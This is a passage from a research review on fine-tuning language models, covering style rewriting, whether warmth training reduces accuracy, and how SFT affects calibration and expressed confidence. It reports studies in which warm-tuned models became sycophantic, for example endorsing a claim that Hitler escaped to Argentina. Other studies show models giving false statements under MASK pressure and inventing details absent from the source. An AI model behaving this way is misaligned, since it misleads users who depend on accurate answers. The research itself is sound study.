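The human originals were somewhat longer than the rewrites and used a few contractions. Mistral's versions were far longer than the originals and used more than twice as many contractions. Mistral also added commas when it should have removed them. BART-large came much closer to the originals in length and comma use.

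Mistral trained on only about 4,000 passages, while BART-large went through the whole set five times, so the difference between them may not be due to model size. The contractions are also partly an artifact. Paneru had told the Llama models to avoid them, so the trained model had to add nearly every contraction that appeared in an original.

Paneru scores each feature by how far the output has moved from the input towards the target:

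shift = (output − input) / (target − input)

A score of 1 is exactly right, and anything higher is an overshoot. Mistral's score for length would be about 4 if Paneru did not cap scores at 2. Averaged over 11 features, Mistral scored 1.28 and BART-large 0.83, so BART-large did better because its average was closer to 1. The plain version of the Harwick paragraph keeps one adjective, "oldest", which states a fact. Deleting it would raise the adjective score to 1.14 but make the text worse.

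Measures of similarity can also give a high score to a rewrite that leaves the style unchanged. *RT-SFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to change the style of sentences, using training pairs made by translating text into Chinese or German and back. The model matched the target style more often than both alternatives in all four domains tested. But returning the original sentence scored very high on word overlap with the correct answer, even though it almost never achieved the new style. A test of plain rewriting therefore needs to check separately that the puffery is gone and that the facts are still there.

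### Neutral reference prose

None of these experiments tested whether demonstrations can teach a model to write neutral reference prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues and Paech and colleagues worked with literary and creative writing. Marquardt and Brule started from Wikipedia passages but trained their models to sound less like those passages, and they list formal tone for future work. Paneru included academic and technical writing among the human texts, but measured features such as commas and word length, not promotional tone.

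A developer could start by applying the method from the author experiment to well-edited encyclopedia articles. The developer would have a model reduce each article to a list of facts, then train an assistant to turn the list back into the article. The training answers would be human prose that volunteers had already edited for neutrality.

But if the list leaves out a fact that appears in the article, the demonstration trains the model to add details it wasn't given. The fine-tuned Han Kang excerpt included a rice bowl and a gas burner that aren't in the original passage. Such details make a scene in a novel more vivid, but in an article about a town they would be fabrications, and a plain style would make them harder to spot. The developer would have to check every list against its article and remove any sentence from the article that the list doesn't support.

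## Does a warmer tone make a model less accurate?

Training a model to change its tone can also change how often it is right. Researchers have studied this most closely for warmth, meaning friendly language that shows care for the user, and they disagree about whether warmth itself causes errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that five models made more errors after SFT on warm demonstrations, and concluded that warmth was the cause. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that similar training lowered accuracy about as much when it left the tone unchanged.

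Both studies started from finished assistants, so they show the effects of further SFT and not of the original SFT on a base model.

### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of exchanges between users and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping every fact the same. They then fine-tuned five assistants on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

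The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Some versions of the questions began with a personal remark, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and some ended with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. GPT-4o graded the replies. On a sample, its grades matched one human grader's 90% of the time and another's 86%.

Errors on plain questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, so the paper's headline figure of 10 to 30 points describes the worse cases. The table gives the fall in accuracy for each model, in percentage points, averaged over the four sets of questions:

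| | Plain question | Sad user | User suggests a wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10 | 21 | 13 | 28 |
| Mistral Small | 15 | 9 | 13 | 14 |

Warmth training raised errors by an average of 7.4 points, and by 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. The two Llama models and Qwen account for this larger increase, as the table shows. The warm versions of GPT-4o and Mistral lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions.

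Ibrahim and colleagues report that the warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with users who were wrong, a behavior called sycophancy. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped, the warm Mistral model replied that many believe he "found refuge in Argentina". But the original models also did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer. For Llama 70B, the suggestion lowered accuracy by 6 or 7 points both before and after the warm training, although the warm version was less accurate overall.

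*Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026 under a more cautious title, in which warmth "can reduce accuracy". The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives the same headline range of 10 to 30 points.

### The cold control

A warm model differs from its original both in tone and in having had extra training, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether that training had damaged the models' general abilities. Scores on a broad knowledge test and on school mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 64% to 55%.

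They also trained cold versions of Qwen 32B and Llama 70B with the same settings, using warm replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Averaged over the four sets of questions, cold Qwen stayed within about 1 point of the original in every condition, and cold Llama was 4 to 8 points more accurate than the original. Because GPT-4o made the cold replies from the warm ones, any facts it lost while adding warmth would probably be missing from both. Lost facts are therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.

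This is good evidence that tone affected accuracy in those two models. It doesn't show how much of the loss came from warmth, because the cold tone was also a change from the original. Llama's improvement suggests that a direct style helps on these questions. The extra training might have lowered Qwen's score by a few points, which the colder style then made up for. If so, the warm version's loss would include those points too. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model to write plainly, since the cold replies were closer to neutral reference prose than the warm ones.

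### The same conversations with the tone unchanged

Shi and colleagues argue that the accuracy loss comes mainly from distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training examples and the tasks it later does. ShareGPT consists of long, meandering chats, while most of the tests consist of separate factual questions. Training changes parameters that the model uses for every answer, so fitting the chats can make it worse at tasks they don't cover, an effect researchers call forgetting.

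Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly before it is trained to sound warmer and 70% after. Measuring how much of that drop comes from warmth requires a control, which is a copy of the model trained on the same conversations in their original tone. If the control also scores 70%, the warmer tone didn't reduce accuracy. If it scores 78%, the warmer tone accounts for 8 of the 10 points lost.

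To build one, Shi and colleagues reconstructed the ShareGPT dataset at a larger size, with 15,870 conversations in three variants. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies, the second used the warm style from the earlier study, and the third used an adaptive tone that depended on the type of question. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3 8B. These are some of the changes from each model's original score, in percentage points:

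| | Llama: unchanged tone | Llama: warm | Qwen: unchanged tone | Qwen: warm | DeepSeek: unchanged tone | DeepSeek: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

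MASK pressures a model to say something false, for instance by asking for an article that proves the Moon landing was a hoax. It then checks whether the reply contradicts what the model otherwise indicates it believes.

Outside mathematics, which the earlier study tested separately, the warm version was more accurate than the unchanged-tone version in seven of the 12 comparisons and less accurate in four. So most of the accuracy loss in these models would have occurred without the warmer tone. Trivia may be an exception. The warm versions of Llama and Qwen each lost 4 points more than the unchanged-tone versions, but with 500 questions a gap that small could be chance.

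The control set uses ChatGPT's original replies, while a language model rewrote the replies in the warm set. If the rewriting also made the original answers clearer or better organized, it could have hidden some of the harm from warmth. A better control would have the same model paraphrase the replies without changing their tone.

### Demonstrations matched to the tests

If distribution shift causes the drop in accuracy, the drop should be smaller when the demonstrations resemble the tests. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 prompts from ten datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, safety and mental health, and had GPT-4o answer each one twice. One set of answers was warm throughout. In the other, the tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm towards mistaken users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

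With the matched data, warm training lowered Llama's mathematics score by 1 point and did not lower its scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. DeepSeek lost 2 points on MedQA and none on the other three tests. Qwen gained 2 points on MedQA and lost 2 to 4 on the other three. These losses are much smaller than those from ShareGPT.

Shi and colleagues credit the match between training and test, but the matched set was also less than a third of the size, so the models had less training in which to forget. The mathematics and medicine prompts came from the training portions of the datasets used for the tests, so practice on similar questions could have offset a loss elsewhere.

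Warm training still did badly on MASK, which had no counterpart in the matched data:

| Share of honest answers on MASK | Original | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Honesty fell in all three warm models, and the adaptive version was more honest than the warm one each time. The 7-point gap for DeepSeek is about nine of the 125 questions, which is weak evidence alone, but the gaps for Llama and Qwen are much larger. Models trained on the same prompts were therefore less honest when every training answer was warm.

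Nobody trained a version on the matched data with its tone unchanged, so we don't know how much of the drop from the original comes from warmth. The adaptive answers may also have differed in content. A firm reply to a mistaken user has to contradict the user, so training on such replies teaches disagreement as well as tone. This could help explain why the adaptive Llama sided with users' stated opinions slightly less often than the original did, though it still did so about 90% of the time.

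An adaptive tone doesn't prevent factual errors either. With the ShareGPT data, the adaptive versions scored higher on MASK than the original models but lost 5 to 12 points on TriviaQA. In one example from the matched data, the models were asked which charity followed a 1961 article in *The Observer*. The adaptive DeepSeek model correctly named Amnesty International, but dated the article to November 1960 and said it was about Northern Ireland. The original model gave the right date, 28 May 1961. A test that checks only the charity's name would count both answers as correct and miss the adaptive model's errors.

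Getting a model to choose the right tone remains difficult. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but they also failed more often to validate users who deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe. The experiment used prompts instead of SFT, but a developer writing demonstrations would have to avoid the same overcorrection.

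### What remains disputed

Shi and colleagues show that a warm model's lower score, compared with its original, does not prove that warmth caused the drop. But they do not discuss the cold control, which was meant to address this objection. If ShareGPT's conversations had caused the loss in Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, the cold versions should have lost accuracy too, unless their directness offset the loss.

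The two studies also tested different things. The only model they share is Llama 3.1 8B, which had no cold control. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, it lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but a lot when users were sad. Shi and colleagues also tested emotional questions, and found little sign that emotion made the warm Llama's factual answers much worse than the original model's. However, those tests used the matched data, which has no unchanged-tone control.

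Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily, with one pass through 15,870 conversations, while the earlier models went through 1,617 twice. They used twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. Both differences make forgetting more likely. A small amount of warm training on a large model could therefore do harm mainly through tone, while heavier training on a small model does so mainly through forgetting.

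Some of the apparent forgetting may have more to do with the answer format. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 8B scored 77% on school mathematics in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who let it reason step by step. It scored 39% in the study by Shi and colleagues, whose example prompt asks for a bare number in a fixed format. One of Shi and colleagues' warm prompts raised that score to 65%, probably because its detailed instructions helped the model organize its reasoning. A 14-point fall on such a test doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot any mathematics.

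The prompting experiments are the best reason to doubt that distribution shift explains all of the lost accuracy, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters and so can't cause forgetting. As Shi and colleagues made the prompt warmer over five steps, GPT-4o mini's mathematics score fell at each step, from 91.5% to 84.6%. The warm prompt that raised Llama 8B's mathematics score also lowered its scores on TruthfulQA, from 74% to 58%, and MedQA, from 55% to 43%. In the earlier study, a warm prompt lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy on plain questions by 4 points but raised Llama 70B's by the same amount. So warmth can reduce accuracy without any training, though not in every model or on every task, and Shi and colleagues go too far in saying that it "is not the root cause".

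*Emergent sycophancy*, a blog post, describes a small experiment with a better-matched control. GPT-4o wrote new answers to 2,500 ShareGPT questions, and the experimenter trained a control model on those answers and other models on warm and cold rewrites of them. In simulated conversations with an increasingly deluded user, the warm model did worse than the control and the cold model did better. This suggests that tone affects sycophancy, but the experiment used only nine conversation scripts, and the control also went along with some of the delusions.

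The experimenter had trouble reproducing the original test of false beliefs. A user's wrong suggestion improved the model's answers about as often as it made them worse. Some TruthfulQA questions also had doubtful answer keys, such as one about what happens if you open an umbrella indoors. The experimenter did not have the original code or data, so the problem may be in the reproduction.

A decisive experiment would train warm, cold and neutral copies of small and large models on replies paraphrased by the same model, then test them on prompts in which a sad user suggests a wrong answer. The largest losses in accuracy appeared on such prompts, but neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested a neutral control on them.

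## Does fine-tuning make a model overconfident?

Finished assistants are usually more overconfident than the base models they come from. SFT causes part of this, and how much depends on the demonstrations and the length of training. In most direct comparisons, preference training and reinforcement learning damage calibration more than SFT does.

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns internally, which can differ from the confidence its text expresses. Whether a model can learn to hedge or decline a question is a separate matter.

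### Two measures of calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence, typically ten bins each 10 percentage points wide. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

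The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and ten with 60%, and gets six right in each group:

| | Ten answers at 90% | Ten answers at 60% | All 20 |
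|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.30 | 0 | **0.15** (ECE) |
| Squared difference, each right answer | 0.01 | 0.16 | |
| Squared difference, each wrong answer | 0.81 | 0.36 | |
| Average squared difference | 0.33 | 0.24 | **0.285** (Brier score) |

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. If the model gave all 20 answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be 0 because 12 of them are correct, but a user still couldn't tell which answers to trust. The Brier score would fall only to 0.24.

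Some studies therefore measure ranking, often with AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 0.5, no better than guessing. But AUROC can't reveal overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If they all moved into the range from 90% to 100% in the same order, the score wouldn't change.

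### Why base models tend to be calibrated

The pretraining loss penalizes too much confidence as well as too little. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence the next word is "river" 60% of the time and "lake" the rest of the time. A model that gives "river" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of

−0.6 × ln 0.9 − 0.4 × ln 0.1 = 0.98

Lowering that probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.67, the lowest possible value. A model that sees trillions of tokens can't memorize most of them, so it does best by matching the frequencies.

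This accounts for single words, but people usually want to know how sure a model is of a claim, whatever the wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured this by drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

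Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why base models might be calibrated in this sense without being trained for it. If a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its answers agree, it could reduce its loss by making every wording of its most common answer slightly less likely on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn, which is plausible but not proved. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before generating its first word, how its answers are likely to be distributed.

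The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly, but not when it reasons at length, because it can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. The results of more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics mostly match this prediction. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they were underconfident. Their most common answer to a school mathematics problem was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next.

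Since SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, the theory gives no reason to expect SFT itself to cause overconfidence. But the theory's guarantee covers only questions like those in the training data, and many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were overconfident.

### Finished assistants and the chat template

Researchers have known about this contrast since at least 2023, when OpenAI published its GPT-4 report. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) cite that report in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* as early evidence that post-training harms calibration. They suspected that the chat template might contribute to the harm, because earlier studies had tested assistants only with the template and base models only without it.

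They took six pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and gave them multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The confidence in each option was the probability of its letter. These are the averages over the six pairs:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
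| Post-trained model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training raised the ECE by 13.1 points (one point is 0.01) and the template added another 2.7, so the template accounts for only a small part of the increase.

The rise in ECE varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, post-training raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.057 to 0.080, and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.384. The smaller model's ECE rose more in every family, and the two 4-billion-parameter models account for about two-thirds of the average rise.

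Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then asked for the model's confidence in three ways, and it was higher for the model's "own" answer each time:

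| | Average over six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | +16 points | +8 points |
| A percentage | +18 points | +11 points |
| A choice from "very low" to "very high" | +27 points | +22 points |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers were in the assistant's message, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the model was asked. When they were in the user's message, it was lower but still too high, between 135% and 243%.

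Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making models trust the user's answer more. A simple remedy may be to move a model's answer into a user message before asking how likely the answer is to be right. Some of the difference may come from wording, though, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Neither result isolates SFT, because the comparison covers post-training as a whole and tests the template only in finished models.

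### How SFT could spoil calibration

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but changes the conditions under which that loss encourages good calibration. One change is that developers often train several times on a fairly small set of demonstrations. The model has to predict unseen answers on the first pass, but on later passes it can lower the loss by giving the answers it remembers a higher probability, even if it had no good grounds for predicting them. If the answer in one demonstration is "river" and the model sees it five times, it gets the lowest loss on that demonstration by giving "river" a probability of 1, even though "river" is right in only 60% of similar sentences.

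Fine-tuning data usually has only one answer per prompt, which also contributes to overconfidence. If someone asks for a good introduction to Roman history, any of a dozen titles could be a reasonable answer. If a dozen demonstrations each gave a different title, the model would learn to spread its probability among them. With only one demonstration, the loss rewards putting all the probability on one title. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes overconfidence to the loss itself, because its target is always 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the rest. But pretraining has the same target and doesn't produce the same overconfidence. Having a single answer per prompt probably increases overconfidence most when there are few enough demonstrations for the model to memorize.

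The third possible cause is distribution shift, the mismatch between demonstrations and later use discussed earlier for warmth training. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions like those in its demonstrations right, and learns to be about 95% confident. If users then ask harder questions and it gets only 60% of them right, that level of confidence is far too high.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It uses an existing upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data. The limit rises as a model's internal features become more redundant, and earlier studies found that fine-tuning tends to increase this redundancy. A higher limit allows a larger error but doesn't show that one occurs, so this is only a possible explanation.

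*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a model's existing knowledge affects whether fine-tuning makes it overconfident. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets of multiple-choice science questions that differed in how many the model could already answer. When it could already answer the questions, its accuracy on test questions leveled off after about 200 training steps, but its confidence kept rising and ended above 85% on average for right and wrong answers alike. When the questions were new to it, accuracy and confidence rose together.

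Once a model picks the right option on nearly every training question, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident.

Fine-tuning data shouldn't necessarily exclude everything the model has already learned. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the familiar questions, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on new facts led models to hallucinate. They started from instruction-tuned models, so their results concern further SFT of an assistant.

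### Confidence scores before and after SFT

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) looked at longer answers from six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering and school mathematics. It tested 12 ways of scoring confidence, for a total of 216 combinations of model, task and score. Some scores use token probabilities, and others measure how much a model's answers vary over repeated attempts. The study measured how well each score ranked outputs by quality, not expected calibration error (ECE).

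SFT made the ranking worse in 112 combinations (statistically significant in 43) and better in 104 (significant in 47). The study concludes that SFT changes the reliability of confidence scores in ways nobody can predict.

The near-even split may be partly an artifact. One score is average token probability, and another is average entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over possible tokens. When BART, a small older model, learned to answer questions, the result for probability rose by 0.63 and the result for entropy fell by 0.64. The two also moved by almost equal and opposite amounts in nearly every other case. High entropy means low confidence, so we'd expect this pattern if the study had ranked outputs by entropy without reversing its sign. Some of the "worse" results would then be improvements, and vice versa.

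A separate analysis compared each model's individual outputs after one pass over the data with its outputs at the end of training. The sign problem doesn't affect its results for average token probability, because a higher value does mean more confidence. In 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task, outputs that gained confidence while losing quality outnumbered those that lost confidence while gaining quality. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, the shares were 51% and 12%. Translation with Flan-T5, another older model, was an exception, at 2% and 80%. When the study repeated the analysis with a score based on how much a model's answers vary, underconfidence was the more common error. That result could have the sign problem, because high variation also means low confidence.

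On some tasks, models also tended to give slightly higher confidence to outputs that resembled the training examples. This fits the idea of a mismatch between confidence and correctness, since an answer in a familiar form can still be wrong.

Lu, Fan and Xu (*HyperLens*, 2026) looked for rising confidence inside the model. They took the internal state partway through the layers, ran it through the model's last few layers, and measured how concentrated the predicted probabilities were. They did this for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, apparently the post-trained versions, before and after SFT on four ordinary datasets for mathematics, coding, logic and general questions.

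Accuracy fell in almost every case after fine-tuning. Llama's score on easier competition mathematics dropped from 52% to 24%, and Qwen's on easier logic problems from 71% to 44%. The models also usually became confident at earlier layers. Lu and colleagues call this "blind confidence" and think SFT taught the models to skip a stage of uncertainty they needed to find the right answer.

Training on terse solutions may have hurt accuracy by removing the reasoning, which would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. On mathematics and code, the fine-tuned Qwen wrote much shorter answers and left out its working, and its confidence per token built up more slowly than before. The study found higher confidence alongside lower accuracy, which is a warning sign, but it didn't measure calibration because it never compared the two question by question. It also tested about 100 questions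 per dataset.

### Label smoothing

If SFT causes overconfidence by rewarding a probability of 1, one remedy is to lower the target. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the target away from the demonstrated token and divides it equally among all K tokens in the vocabulary:

- target for the demonstrated token = 1 − β + β/K
- target for every other token = β/K

In the earlier example, the model chose between a plain word, "vibrant" and everything else. With β = 0.1, the targets for these three options become 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The gradient is still the prediction minus the target, so if the plain word's probability rises above 0.93, training now pushes it back down. With a real vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, the demonstrated token's target is almost exactly 0.9.

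Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three models on three public sets of demonstrations, with and without smoothing. They used only SFT. These are the ECEs on MMLU:

| Demonstrations | Mistral 7B: plain SFT | Mistral 7B: smoothed | Llama 3 8B: plain SFT | Llama 3 8B: smoothed | Gemma 2 2B: plain SFT | Gemma 2 2B: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
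| Tülu 3 mixture | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing reduced the error in all nine cases, usually by more than half, and accuracy never changed by more than about one point. This is strong evidence that plain SFT left the models with avoidable overconfidence.

Under plain SFT, Llama's error was three times as large with Alpaca as with OpenHermes, although the loss was the same. An error of 0.038 is small, so SFT doesn't have to leave a model badly calibrated. These numbers compare two kinds of SFT, so they don't measure how much error SFT added to the base model, though Huang, Lu and Zeng report that calibration did deteriorate.

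Smoothing helped Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters less than it helped the 8-billion-parameter model. The proposed explanation is that a small model computes its token scores from a shorter list of internal numbers, which limits how far one score can rise above the rest, while a large vocabulary adds more competing tokens. This makes it hard for the model to become very confident, and smoothing doesn't correct underconfidence.

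Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this account well. It is small and has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it benefited the most. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this partly to a cap on Gemma 2's scores. That is puzzling, since a cap would normally make high confidence harder to reach.

Smoothing also lowers the target probability for every demonstration, including those where the model's low confidence is justified. Wang and colleagues instead add a smoothing penalty only where the loss is already low, a sign that the model has learned the answer. Across seven tasks, this reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

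### SFT compared with the later stages

The public checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B allow a rough division of the blame. *The Alignment Paradox* gives results for 22,267 trivia questions at each stage and counts the answers to which the model gave at least 95% confidence, averaged over the answer's tokens:

| | Answers at 95% or more | Of these, wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 8B) | about 1,500 | 63 | 4% |
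| After SFT | about 3,200 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | about 5,400 | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 6,300 | 852 | 13% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, but it also doubled the number of confident answers, most of which were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong is therefore a fairer measure, and it doubled. SFT accounts for about a quarter of the total increase in confident errors and about 40% of the increase in that share. DPO and reinforcement learning account for the rest.

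These proportions are approximate. Confidence is measured per token, so a three-token answer with each token at exactly 95% has an overall probability of only 86%. An error rate above 5% therefore isn't necessarily a sign of overconfidence. The study's figures are also inconsistent. It gives 38 confident errors for the base model in one place and 63 for the same model in another, and it reports both that post-training raised accuracy on these questions and that post-training lowered it. The steady rise from stage to stage is more believable than any single number.

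SFT seems to have had less effect in a second model family, built on Mistral 7B. Its SFT checkpoint answers in full sentences, and harmless choices of wording lower their average probability, so hardly any answers reached 95%. At a threshold of 80%, the base model made 1,341 confident errors and the SFT checkpoint made 1,473. Nakkiran and colleagues provide a more informative comparison because they grouped answers by meaning, which removes the effect of wording. They tested the same base model with closely related SFT and DPO checkpoints. The base model and the SFT checkpoint were both better calibrated than the DPO checkpoint, which was clearly overconfident.

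In theory, DPO is more likely than SFT to make a model overconfident. SFT rewards a model for matching the frequency of answers in its data, while DPO rewards it for widening the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, regardless of how often the preferred answer is right.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning by training Qwen3 4B Instruct on the same data with each method. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, the rejected answer in each preference pair was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty string, so ordinary preference data might do less harm.

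*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Models trained with GRPO gained more accuracy but stayed overconfident, while those trained with SFT were much better calibrated, even on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests this is because the starting model rarely produced a moderately confident decision after reasoning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows, so GRPO had few such decisions to reward.

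By contrast, an older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found that instruction tuning harmed the calibration of the original LLaMA 7B, especially with machine-written demonstrations, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback then left calibration about the same. Updating only a small number of parameters limited the damage. The choice of data may explain some of the conflict, since one of the study's datasets was Alpaca, which also gave the worst results for Mistral and Llama in the smoothing experiments. The study also measured confidence in single tokens, so a model that had simply settled on one phrasing could look overconfident.

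Reinforcement learning can make some uses of a model's confidence worse, but not all. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT on another model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, using copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and the same pool of mathematics problems. One test measured whether a model's confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. On the largest test set, AUROC was 0.61 for the original model, 0.58 after SFT and 0.26 after reinforcement learning. A score below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more confident about the problems it failed than about those it solved.

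After the reasoning, the order reversed. The researchers had each model attempt every problem many times and took a majority vote among the most confident tenth of its attempts. Counting only these attempts, instead of all of them, raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the SFT model. These tests only check how well a model's confidence ranks its answers, so the model trained by reinforcement learning could still have been overconfident throughout.

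## Can demonstrations teach a model to say how sure it is?

Demonstrations can teach a model to hedge on answers that are likely to be wrong, but only if someone first tests what that model knows. People write most demonstrations without doing this, and training on them can make the model invent answers more often.

The previous section covered a model's internal probabilities. Verbalized confidence is how sure the model tells the user it is, either as a percentage or through hedges such as "probably" and "I think". Cautious wording is easy to teach because it is a matter of style, but using it on the answers that are likely to be wrong is a separate, harder skill. Declining to answer is also a separate, harder skill, and a model can learn it so thoroughly that it declines questions it could answer correctly.

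A model can hedge often without conveying anything about its knowledge. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while changing the roles in the conversation. The models expressed little uncertainty in a neutral setting, but almost always expressed some when the prompt cast them as a citizen answering a monarch. How well cautious wording matched wrong answers also varied greatly between roles.

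### What the writer knows and what the model knows

The hedges in a demonstration reflect what its writer knew, which may differ from what the model knows. Suppose a local historian writes, without hedging, that a town's market was founded in 1887. If the model has never seen that date, it learns to state dates it doesn't know. If another writer is unsure of the capital of Australia and writes "I think it's Canberra", the model learns to hedge about a fact it knows.

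Ordinary demonstrations commonly include facts that the model can't reliably recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the answers in 3,468 crowd-written demonstrations into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base version of Qwen3 4B five differently worded questions, twice each. They counted the claim as known if the model gave a correct answer to at least two of the questions and a contradictory answer to no more than two. By this test, the model knew 79% of the claims.

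To see why the placement of hedges matters, take 100 questions of which a model can answer 60, and let it hedge 40 of its answers:

| | Hedges placed at random | 30 hedges on wrong answers, 10 on right ones | All 40 hedges on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are right | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Unhedged answers that are right | 36 of 60 (60%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |

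The model sounds equally cautious in all three cases. But when the hedges are placed at random, a user who double-checks only the hedged answers will miss 24 of the 40 errors. If the model declined to answer in those places instead of hedging, the user would lose 24 right answers and avoid 16 wrong ones.

### Unfamiliar examples and invented answers

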